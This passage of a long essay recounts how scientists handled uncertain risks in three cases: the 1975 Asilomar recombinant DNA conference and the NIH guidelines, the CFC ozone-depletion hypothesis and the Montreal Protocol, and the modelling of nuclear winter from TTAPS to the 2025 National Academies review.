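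About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. Berg thought scientists would get bored if they discussed only risks, so the organisers put new results on the programme too. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might have to pay if an experiment harmed somebody. Berg recalled that some scientists "blanched", and he thought the lawyers' session changed the outcome.

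The organisers expected to lose a vote on their recommendations and planned not to hold one. When Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for a show of hands, no more than five or six people opposed any part. Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg voted against the statement. Cohen later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to express them.

The vote is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the participants thought the work was. Many wanted to act before the government did, and some feared lawsuits. There was also a bias in the other direction. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his fears if his own work had been affected.

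### Rules that could be relaxed

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
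| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No drawing up liquids by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a virulent germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |
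| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | None considered adequate |

The scientists at Asilomar also deferred work with more than ten litres of culture if the product might be harmful. Their most original precaution was to breed bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which they thought could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They wanted strict rules at first, with regular reviews so that the rules could be loosened as evidence came in.

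NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines, but Grace found that they complied more carefully than most universities, since they had more money for safety and more to lose. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council imposed its own temporary ban and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

NIH soon relaxed its strict rules for recombinant DNA research. In December 1977, *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported an overflow crowd at an NIH meeting on whether to relax them. NIH finished a major revision a year later, then revised the rules about every three months. By 2015, according to Grace, they placed few constraints on the research.

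### Testing the fear in mice

By 1977 specialists in infectious disease agreed almost unanimously that K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not colonise a normal gut or become infectious by gaining a bit of foreign DNA. The modified organisms that researchers had tested also competed poorly with ordinary ones. But nobody had yet put a cancer virus into the bacteria to see what happened. *Time* reported that NIH would soon begin such "worst case" experiments in a sealed trailer behind barbed wire in Bethesda, Maryland.

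The NIH researchers used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in rodents. If bacteria could pass viral genes to an animal, mice would probably show it. To interpret the result, the researchers had to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) reported that bare DNA injected into mice was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than whole virus. A typical infective dose was 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

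The group also gave mice live, weakened *E. coli* carrying a single copy of the viral DNA, by mouth and by injection, and found no infection. In these tests, the virus's genes were less dangerous to mice in bacteria than in the virus itself.

These findings applied to one well-known virus in one weakened strain, and the researchers tested only small mammals. The findings couldn't show what an unknown virus hidden in animal DNA might do, or how altered bacteria would behave in soil or sewage over many years. Krimsky concluded that the NIH-sponsored tests left some core questions about new hazards unresolved.

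The historian Susan Wright makes a more serious charge. According to Grist, she found a transcript of a planning meeting in which scientists discussed avoiding known pathogens because these would look worse to the public, even though they would make a better test. One scientist called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that even the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours. This would not contradict the feeding results, since bare DNA also infected mice when researchers injected it. But it would be hard to reconcile with the announcement at a 1979 press conference that the research was "perfectly safe". Grist gives only one side of the dispute, so the charge needs better evidence.

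A later experiment showed that using disabled bacteria, the precaution the conference valued most, was less protective than everyone had assumed. Biologists had disabled *E. coli* by removing a gene it needed to make a nutrient, expecting it to starve outside the laboratory. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that when he and his colleagues broke open ordinary *E. coli* near such a strain, the disabled bacteria lived on what spilled out. The same could happen in a gut or a sewer, where both kinds end up. This weakness did no harm, because the bacteria turned out not to be dangerous.

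Experience provided more reassurance than any single test. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If 300 million similar, independent experiments pass without incident, one can be 95% confident that the chance of an incident is below about one in 100 million per experiment. A risk at that limit would still mean about three incidents on average in the next 300 million. The estimate also doesn't cover experiments that the rules prevented, or harms too slow to notice. Church gave Grace the example of researchers who added a gene called IL-4 to a mousepox virus, expecting to make it less harmful, and instead made it more harmful.

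### Questions on and off the agenda

Berg and colleagues ended their statement with the questions they thought most urgent: how well laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, whether foreign DNA helped or hindered them, whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals, and how to detect an escape. They noted that molecular biologists did not usually do this kind of research and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. Critics complained that the organisers had left out such specialists, along with other experts on health and the environment.

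Most of these questions became easier as people studied them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in 1981 that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought the early fears of accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes were ill-founded, though it did not consider the techniques "totally without risk".

The organisers left out military uses because they felt they had no control over them. Yet one of the conference's working groups warned that these might be the greatest danger, and called for a treaty to ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. Baltimore wrote to the US arms-control agency to ask whether it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marks both events and contrasts a meeting of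 individual scientists with a treaty between states.

After the Soviet Union fell, people learned that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to make germs more virulent and resistant to vaccines. Church thinks the Asilomar scientists should have been considering deliberate misuse. Baltimore is less worried about engineered germs, because natural ones are already well tested, and he thinks the debate may have drawn attention away from them. Both concerns are about coordination, and experiments on laboratory bacteria could not have resolved them.

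The organisers also excluded the ethics of altering human beings, which Berg defended by arguing that such uses were still far off. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how many people nonetheless saw gene-splicing as the arrival of the engineered humans that writers had imagined in the 1960s. The NIH committee began by judging the safety of bacteria, but by 2015 it mainly oversaw attempts to put DNA into patients.

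Only new uses revealed another gap in the 1975 rules, which assumed that organisms were safe if they were contained. Marken explains in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that this is little help with engineered crops or microbes meant to clean up pollution, because people release them on purpose. Misuse and deliberate release are among the questions that matter most now, but misuse was not on the conference agenda and the rules did not fit deliberate release. Scientists outside the field are also debating organisms that the 1975 statement did not mention, such as mirror bacteria.

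### Whether the caution was worth its cost

Berg said 25 years later that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. On this view, caution held back little research, since the pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. Biochemists also learned from the guidelines how to handle microbes properly, when some had been pouring litres of live culture down the sink. Berg thought the episode won public trust, which helped scientists avoid stricter laws.

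Others remember a harmful false alarm. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Cohen complained that a scientific question had become a witch hunt. Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, later considered it a mistake and estimated the delay to his own work at a couple of years. David Hogness, another signatory, argued in 1977 that a new bureaucracy would hold back benefits such as insulin, which was running short. Some of Berg's colleagues say they should have known better from the start, though they have the benefit of later discoveries.

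The two sides disagree partly about how small a chance of disaster justifies a delay. Suppose the delay cost $1 billion, a disaster would have cost $1 trillion, and the precautions would have halved the probability of a disaster. The delay was then worth its cost if the probability without precautions was above 0.2%. Nobody in 1975 could have shown whether the probability was that high.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in Greater Boston also enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there, and did not hinder research as people often assume. The region now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. But Boston is only one case, and its universities and investors might have attracted the industry under other rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, find that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped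 shape guidelines in both Europe and America, so Europe shared in the benefits and costs of caution.

The pause itself probably also produced little knowledge. The polyoma experiment joined DNA from an animal virus to a plasmid, which the 1974 committee had asked scientists not to do. Scientists could run this decisive test only after the pause had ended and NIH had built a secure enough laboratory. The pause gave people time to agree on rules, which then allowed the research that made most of those rules unnecessary. If NIH had built the laboratory in 1974, it might have been able to relax the rules sooner.

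A real danger would have tested the arrangement more severely. Grace thinks the scientists could have moved some experiments into stricter categories if the evidence had pointed to greater danger. She is less sure that they would have stopped a large part of their field because of a shared suspicion, since many wanted to continue their work and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

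## The ozone layer from 1974 to today

Recombinant DNA turned out to be safe, so biologists' willingness to give up a large part of their field was never tested. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had to give up their product. By 1974 they were producing about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, for spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam.

### The 1974 hypothesis

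Engineers liked CFCs because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic, in amounts that suggested nearly all of it ever released was still in the atmosphere. He wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, asked where the gas would eventually go. Rain doesn't wash CFCs out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere doesn't break them up. They therefore drift for decades until they reach the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up that holds most of the ozone. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

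Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone. Because the chlorine is a catalyst and isn't used up, one atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before other reactions remove it. A trace gas could therefore thin the whole layer.

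In their *Nature* paper of June 1974, Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and could reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently worked out the chlorine cycle while studying rocket exhaust, but had not connected it with spray cans.

Because CFCs have long lifetimes, those already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades after production stopped, so delay would add to the damage. Researchers soon answered two of the questions the hypothesis raised. Balloon measurements in 1975 showed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke up there at about the expected height, and in 1976 James Anderson's instruments detected chlorine monoxide.

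### Forecasts that rose and fell

Predicting how much ozone the world would lose was harder. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual global average loss if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant.

| Year of report | Eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% | First estimate |
| 1979 | About 16.5% | A reaction that helps to free chlorine proved much faster than chemists had thought |
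| 1982 | 5% to 9% | New measurements implied less hydroxyl, which frees chlorine |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | Further corrections in the same direction |

The estimates moved so much because most chlorine in the stratosphere is held at any given moment in two "reservoir" gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. A small change in how quickly these gases form or break up causes a large change in the share of chlorine that can attack ozone. In 1976 Rowland and Molina realised that they had underestimated the role of chlorine nitrate. Correcting this lowered the forecast of ozone loss, and the Academy delayed its first report to take account of it.

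In 1977 Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson measured a reaction between nitric oxide and a short-lived hydrogen compound and found it tens of times faster than previously accepted. The reaction makes hydroxyl (OH), which breaks up hydrogen chloride and frees its chlorine, so the forecast of ozone loss more than doubled. Other laboratories later found that reactions with nitric acid and related gases removed hydroxyl faster than expected, and the forecast fell again.

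The Academy's 1976 range of 2% to 20% ozone loss included every central estimate it published over the next eight years, so it had estimated its own uncertainty well. By 1984 the range looked much narrower, but chemists had only improved the numbers for reactions already in their models. A funder who trusted the 1984 range might well have cut the research budget.

### The hole nobody predicted

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone above Halley Bay since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs of destroying it. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure (NOAA 2026), so by this measure the layer over Halley Bay had shrunk from about three millimetres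 to two. The models had predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades, mostly at about twice the height where the ozone was disappearing.

Farman had noticed low readings several years earlier but suspected his ageing instrument, so he waited until a replacement gave the same result. NASA's software had marked very low satellite readings as probable errors but kept them, contrary to a popular story that they were thrown away. NASA scientists were still checking these readings when Farman's paper came out, and they then confirmed that the hole covered an area the size of a continent.

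In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed an explanation that relied on clouds. During the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong wind called the polar vortex isolates the air over the pole. This air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere, and the two reservoir gases react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which keeps nitrogen compounds from binding the chlorine again. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms that destroy ozone.

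The remaining difficulty was that the 1974 cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are very scarce at that height in the polar spring. Molina and Luisa Molina showed in 1987 that chlorine monoxide molecules can pair up instead. Sunlight then breaks the pairs apart and releases both chlorine atoms without the need for free oxygen atoms.

Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the modellers had left out an important reaction. They omitted the cloud reaction because they treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases. The stratosphere is so dry that clouds are rare outside the polar regions, and few chemists thought reactions on surfaces there mattered. In the laboratory, they had seen reactions on the walls of their glass vessels as contamination and tried to prevent them.

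There were two rival explanations. One group thought a peak in the sun's activity had produced nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Another thought air low in ozone was simply rising from below. Each explanation implied something different about the air inside the hole, so researchers went to measure it.

| Proposed cause | Prediction for air inside the hole | What the expeditions found |
|---|---|---|
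| Chlorine freed on cloud particles | A lot of chlorine monoxide and little nitrogen oxide | Both |
| Solar activity | A lot of nitrogen oxide | Very little |
| Air rising from below | High levels of gases from near the ground | Low levels, which meant that the air had been sinking |

Solomon led the first ozone expedition to McMurdo Station in 1986. Using ground instruments, her team found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine compounds and low levels of nitrogen dioxide, and balloon measurements showed that the ozone loss was mostly between about 12 and 20 kilometres. In 1987 NASA flew a converted spy plane into the vortex from southern Chile. Anderson's instrument on board measured more than a hundred times the chlorine monoxide normally found at that height elsewhere. In August the chlorine monoxide was already there but the ozone was still largely intact. By mid-September, ozone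 fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Neither rival explanation could easily account for the chlorine monoxide appearing before the ozone loss.

The ozone layer was also thinning outside Antarctica. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by about 2% to 3% since 1969. The Academy's 1984 report had put a loss of that size far in the future.

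### An agreement before the proof

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before the scientists released the results of their aircraft measurements. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Its negotiators had deliberately based their case on the global models, because nobody had yet explained the ozone hole.

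The hypothesis led Americans to start avoiding CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the government banned most of them in 1978. Manufacturers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper, or to pumps. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the largest producer, had studied substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1980, when forecasts of ozone loss were falling and regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

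The Protocol created that market, and by the early 1990s DuPont and its British rival ICI were producing HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine. Electronics firms had used another CFC to clean circuit boards, and engineers had expected it to be among the hardest to replace. Some firms switched to water or a solvent made from orange peel, and others found a way to solder that left nothing to clean off. Nortel, a Canadian telephone manufacturer, spent about $1 million on new equipment and reported saving about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

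As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe would have roughly quadrupled by 2100 with no controls and doubled under the 1987 terms. Under the 1992 terms, they expected a peak increase of about 10%.

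### What the phase-out cost

Before the Protocol, an American industry group warned that equipment worth $135 billion depended on CFCs. That figure is not an estimate of what a phase-out would cost, because much of the equipment could run until it wore out. *Falling Prices* (Hart Hodges, 1997) collects estimates that are easier to compare.

| Cost in the United States | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
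|---|---|---|
| Each kilogram of CFCs avoided | $3.55, for a 50% cut over ten years (1988) | $2.45, for complete elimination by 1996 (1993) |
| Increase in the price of a new car | $650 to $1,200 (1993) | $40 to $400 (1997) |

The estimated cost per kilogram fell by 31%, even though the target became much stricter. Hodges chose examples to show that regulation costs less than people predict, which is often but not always true, so his table may overstate the effect. In 2000, James Hammitt made a more careful comparison using forecasts published just before the Protocol. He found that the forecasts were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, but he did not find the same overestimate for the solvent CFC-113. Replacing that solvent was cheap for some firms and expensive for others.

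The phase-out was still expensive. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, or about $3 billion a year. It estimated $459 billion in benefits from less damage to fisheries, crops and materials, not counting any effect on health. These totals were mostly projections and leave out the cost of a second transition, away from HFCs. HFCs don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed at Kigali in 2016 to cut them as well.

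Research on the hazard produced worrying results, but work on the solution was encouraging. Much of the technical progress came only after governments coordinated, because firms did not look seriously for a solution until governments had assured them of a market. The encouraging results therefore do not show that the solution had been easy all along.

### Why other risks may be harder

The economics of replacing CFCs were unusually favorable. A small number of companies made nearly all CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter, and the same companies could profit from selling the replacements. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a refrigerator or a car, so customers hardly noticed the change.

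The United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Protocol would cost the country $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States, the largest consumer, had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members have paid for poorer ones to comply since 1990. In November 2026, governments agreed on a 2027 to 2029 budget of $695 million for this purpose, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Of this, $360 million is new contributions and $335 million is carried over from earlier funding.

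The world was also lucky that industry used chlorine compounds. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine instead. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone tens of times more effectively than chlorine, and it does not need polar clouds to do so. Crutzen thought bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it.

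### The ozone layer in 2026

By the Ozone Secretariat's count, governments had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by 2026. In the Antarctic stratosphere, the level of these substances has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow, as the long atmospheric lifetimes that Molina and Rowland estimated for CFCs imply.

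The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme jointly assess the science of ozone depletion every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. They have since released the executive summary of a new assessment, and the core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

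The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and that its greatest ozone shortfall was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years by average area. NOAA attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, which enlarged the region of cold air. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

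The agreement has also never restricted CFCs and similar substances that factories use up as raw materials, or "feedstocks", for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstocks would escape. The study puts the real share at about 3.6%, and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann and colleagues expect these leaks to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Their date is far later than the 2022 assessment's 2040, probably because it marks when chlorine and bromine return to 1980 levels, which takes longer than the return of ozone itself.

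Governments put off a decision on feedstocks at their 2025 meeting, according to the IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. A year later they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Monitoring has already exposed one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when production should have stopped, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

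### Ten years without the 1974 work

Nobody can check an estimate of what the world would have lost without the 1974 paper. Other chemists might have made the connection within two or three years, since Lovelock's measurements and the chlorine cycle had both been published, but it could also have taken a decade.

Without the earlier research, British scientists would still have found the hole in about 1985. But scientists would have had no obvious cause to investigate, fewer measured reaction rates and probably no instrument ready to detect chlorine monoxide from an aircraft. They might have needed most of another decade to learn what they learned from the expeditions in two years.

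Production would also have been higher. Output of the two main CFCs grew rapidly until 1974, then fell and did not return to its 1974 level until about 1987. If it had grown by 5% a year instead, it would have reached 1.5 million tonnes by 1987, nearly twice the actual figure.

The damage would have lasted much longer than the delay. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so a 20% higher peak would take about 18 more years (100 × ln 1.2) to fall to the same level. CFC-11 lasts about half as long and would take about nine more. If the peak also came ten years later, Antarctic ozone would recover two or three decades after 2066.

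Published scenarios of a world without the treaty give an upper limit to the harm. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says that emissions at the rates of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by mid-century. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a smaller loss, two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065, even though they assumed that emissions would grow by 3% a year. A ten-year delay would have done far less damage than either scenario, because the hole would eventually have forced governments to act.

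The EPA estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. If a ten-year delay had lost 3% of that benefit, there would have been about 69,000 more of these deaths. The 3% is a guess, and the true share could be several times larger or smaller, but two chemists produced the hypothesis in less than a year.

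## Nuclear winter

In 1982 Paul Crutzen, well known for his work on ozone, and John Birks of the University of Colorado estimated how much sunlight smoke would block if a nuclear war burned a million square kilometres of forest. They suggested that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke, but they did not calculate how cold the ground would get. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan made that calculation the following year in *Nuclear winter*, a paper usually called TTAPS after their initials.

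In scientists' current account of nuclear winter, nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and hot air carries the soot upwards. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it further, into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out and it can stay for years. Soot absorbs sunlight but lets most of the Earth's heat escape to space, so the ground cools. Harvests then fail, even in countries far from the war. In the TTAPS model, fires left most of the smoke in the lower atmosphere, where rain normally removes it within weeks. Later models added the lifting by sunlight.

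### Four decades without the question

Scientists soon asked why nobody had predicted nuclear winter earlier. *Nuclear winter: A matter of degrees*, a 1985 review by Levi and Rothman, found that researchers had known most of the relevant facts for years. In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada had cooled Washington, D.C., by several degrees. A few studies in the mid-1960s mentioned that smoke from a nuclear war might affect the climate, but nobody calculated how much.

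Researchers had instead studied other effects on the atmosphere. During the Second World War they feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Later they worried about dust and about nitrogen oxides from the fireballs, which could destroy ozone. The earliest dust studies correctly concluded that a single explosion could not raise enough dust to change the climate. But by the mid-1960s the arsenals were large enough for thousands of explosions, so this finding no longer ruled out that dust from a nuclear war could do so.

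The calculation also needed knowledge from fields that had little contact with each other. All five TTAPS scientists had analysed events such as volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and Martian dust storms. Sagan (1983) writes in the magazine article *Nuclear Winter* that he and his colleagues calculated how much major eruptions should cool the Earth, and that their results agreed well with measurements. They then joined Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years. The US Defense Department had more data on weapons but less reason to ask about the climate. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the department's assessments have covered only the immediate effects that matter in battle, such as blast and local fallout.

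### The first estimates

TTAPS's main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons between the United States and the Soviet Union. To find the amount of smoke, they multiplied four numbers:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share that becomes smoke × share that rain does not remove at once

| | Forests | Inner cities | Outer cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (square kilometres) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
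| Fuel burned (kilograms per square metre) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Share that becomes smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share left after rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (millions of tonnes) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

Cities produce about 60% of this smoke, although they receive only a fifth of the explosive power in the TTAPS scenario. The total is 210 million tonnes, but the errors in the four numbers multiply. If each could be half or double its estimated value, the total could be sixteen times smaller or larger. The US National Academy of Sciences considered a range of 20 to 650 million tonnes in its own study. Levi and Rothman combined their ranges for the four numbers and got 4 to 318 million tonnes.

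The amount matters so much because smoke blocks light exponentially. If M grams of smoke spread evenly over an area A, and each gram absorbs as much light as an opaque screen of k square metres, then

optical depth = k × M / A

share of light not absorbed = e^(−optical depth)

The TTAPS figures give an optical depth of about 1.6 over the Northern Hemisphere, so about 20% of the light from an overhead sun would not be absorbed. With 20 million tonnes of smoke the share would be about 86%, and with 650 million tonnes it would be less than 1%. Light from a lower sun passes through more smoke, so the average share would be lower in every case.

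TTAPS modeled a single column of air over a planet without oceans and calculated that land temperatures would drop by about 30°C within 20 days. They estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and by 70% near coasts.

They also warned that as little as 100 megatons on city centres could cause months of freezing weather. Levi and Rothman found that this warning was based on higher assumptions about fuel and smoke than the main scenario, which made the amount of smoke nearly ten times larger. Although small in megatons, the attack would also have burned a tenth of the built-up area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

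### Milder results, and errors that cancelled

More realistic models included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, and many of them predicted less cooling. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, argued that the change would be more like autumn than winter. But the new models also showed that sunlight could make the smoke last longer by lifting it above the rain. In one simulation of a July war, ten times as much smoke remained after 20 days as would have remained of a substance that did not absorb light.

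In 1990 the TTAPS scientists (Turco, Toon and colleagues) reviewed the evidence in *Climate and Smoke*. They expected an average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C over land in northern middle latitudes, compared with their 1983 estimate of 10 to 25°C for land in general. They had cut some estimates of fuel, such as timber in buildings, to a half or a third of the earliest figures, but they now expected each tonne of fuel to yield five or six times as much soot, and rain to remove 10 to 25% of it instead of 25 to 50%. They wrote that these adjustments had largely offset each other. Browne (1990) presented the same revision as a retreat in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*.

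The averages had changed little, but that is weak evidence that the first estimate was sound. Several of its inputs were wrong by a factor of two or more, and the next corrections might not cancel out.

Politicians and scientists used nuclear winter to support the policies they favoured. Sagan wanted the world's arsenals cut below a threshold he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of his missile-defence programme, and the Pentagon told Congress that it strengthened the case for existing policy. In their literature review, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) found no definitive evidence that the research had much influence on arms reductions. If it had none, its value of information in the 1980s was close to zero, however good the science was. Almost no major studies were published from 1994 to 2006.

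### Smaller wars and the height of the soot

Research resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 bombs of the size used on Hiroshima would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They calculated that the world would cool by an average of 1.25°C and lose a tenth of its rain and snow for several years. They also calculated that with 150 million tonnes of soot, as in a war between the United States and Russia, the world would cool by an average of 7 to 8°C and would still be 4°C cooler after a decade. These averages include the oceans, so they are not directly comparable with the larger figures for land from the 1980s.

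In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, studied the same war between India and Pakistan. They used the same climate model as an earlier team that had predicted 1.6°C of cooling after five years, but found only small effects and no nuclear winter. The results differed because Reisner's team simulated the fires in detail, and in their simulation much less soot reached the stratosphere.

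Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated fire had too little fuel to be typical of a dense city and did not become a firestorm, in which winds blow inwards from every side and feed one huge column of rising air. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory then ran their own simulations in 2020. The soot rose higher than in Reisner's simulation and cooled the climate more, but the effects didn't last as long as the earlier team had predicted.

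Ross thinks institutions explain much of this disagreement. University scientists tend to find severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a large nuclear programme, tend to doubt it. His suspicion is reasonable, but the pattern is less neat than he suggests. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, got more severe results in 2020 than Los Alamos did. Many of the university scientists also campaign for disarmament. The dispute is about the amount of fuel and the shape of the fire, and researchers can measure or simulate both, whatever their motives.

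### From cold to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They calculated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after a war between India and Pakistan with more and larger bombs than in the 2007 study.

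These numbers depend on what people do as well as on the weather. The calculation assumed that countries would stop trading food. Fewer people would die if governments kept some trade going or farmers switched to hardier crops. The famine would be worse if the war also destroyed ports, fuel supplies and fertiliser factories. Five billion deaths would be an unparalleled disaster, but about three billion people would survive, so the estimated famine would not by itself mean human extinction.

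### One question becomes five

By 2025 the question that TTAPS had tried to answer with one model had become at least five separate questions. Congress requested an independent review in 2021, and the US National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which follows the chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society.

| Question | What researchers have learned | What was still unclear in 2025 |
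|---|---|---|
| How much fuel is there? | Early estimates of timber were too high | What modern cities contain, and how much of it would burn |
| How do the fires behave? | Firestorms send smoke higher than spreading fires do | When firestorms form, and how rubble burns |
| How high does the soot go? | Soot above the weather can last for years | How much gets that high, and how much rain removes |
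| How does the climate respond? | A large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole globe | How long the cooling lasts, and how oceans and rainfall respond |
| What happens to food? | Sudden cold would reduce harvests | How farmers, markets and governments would react |

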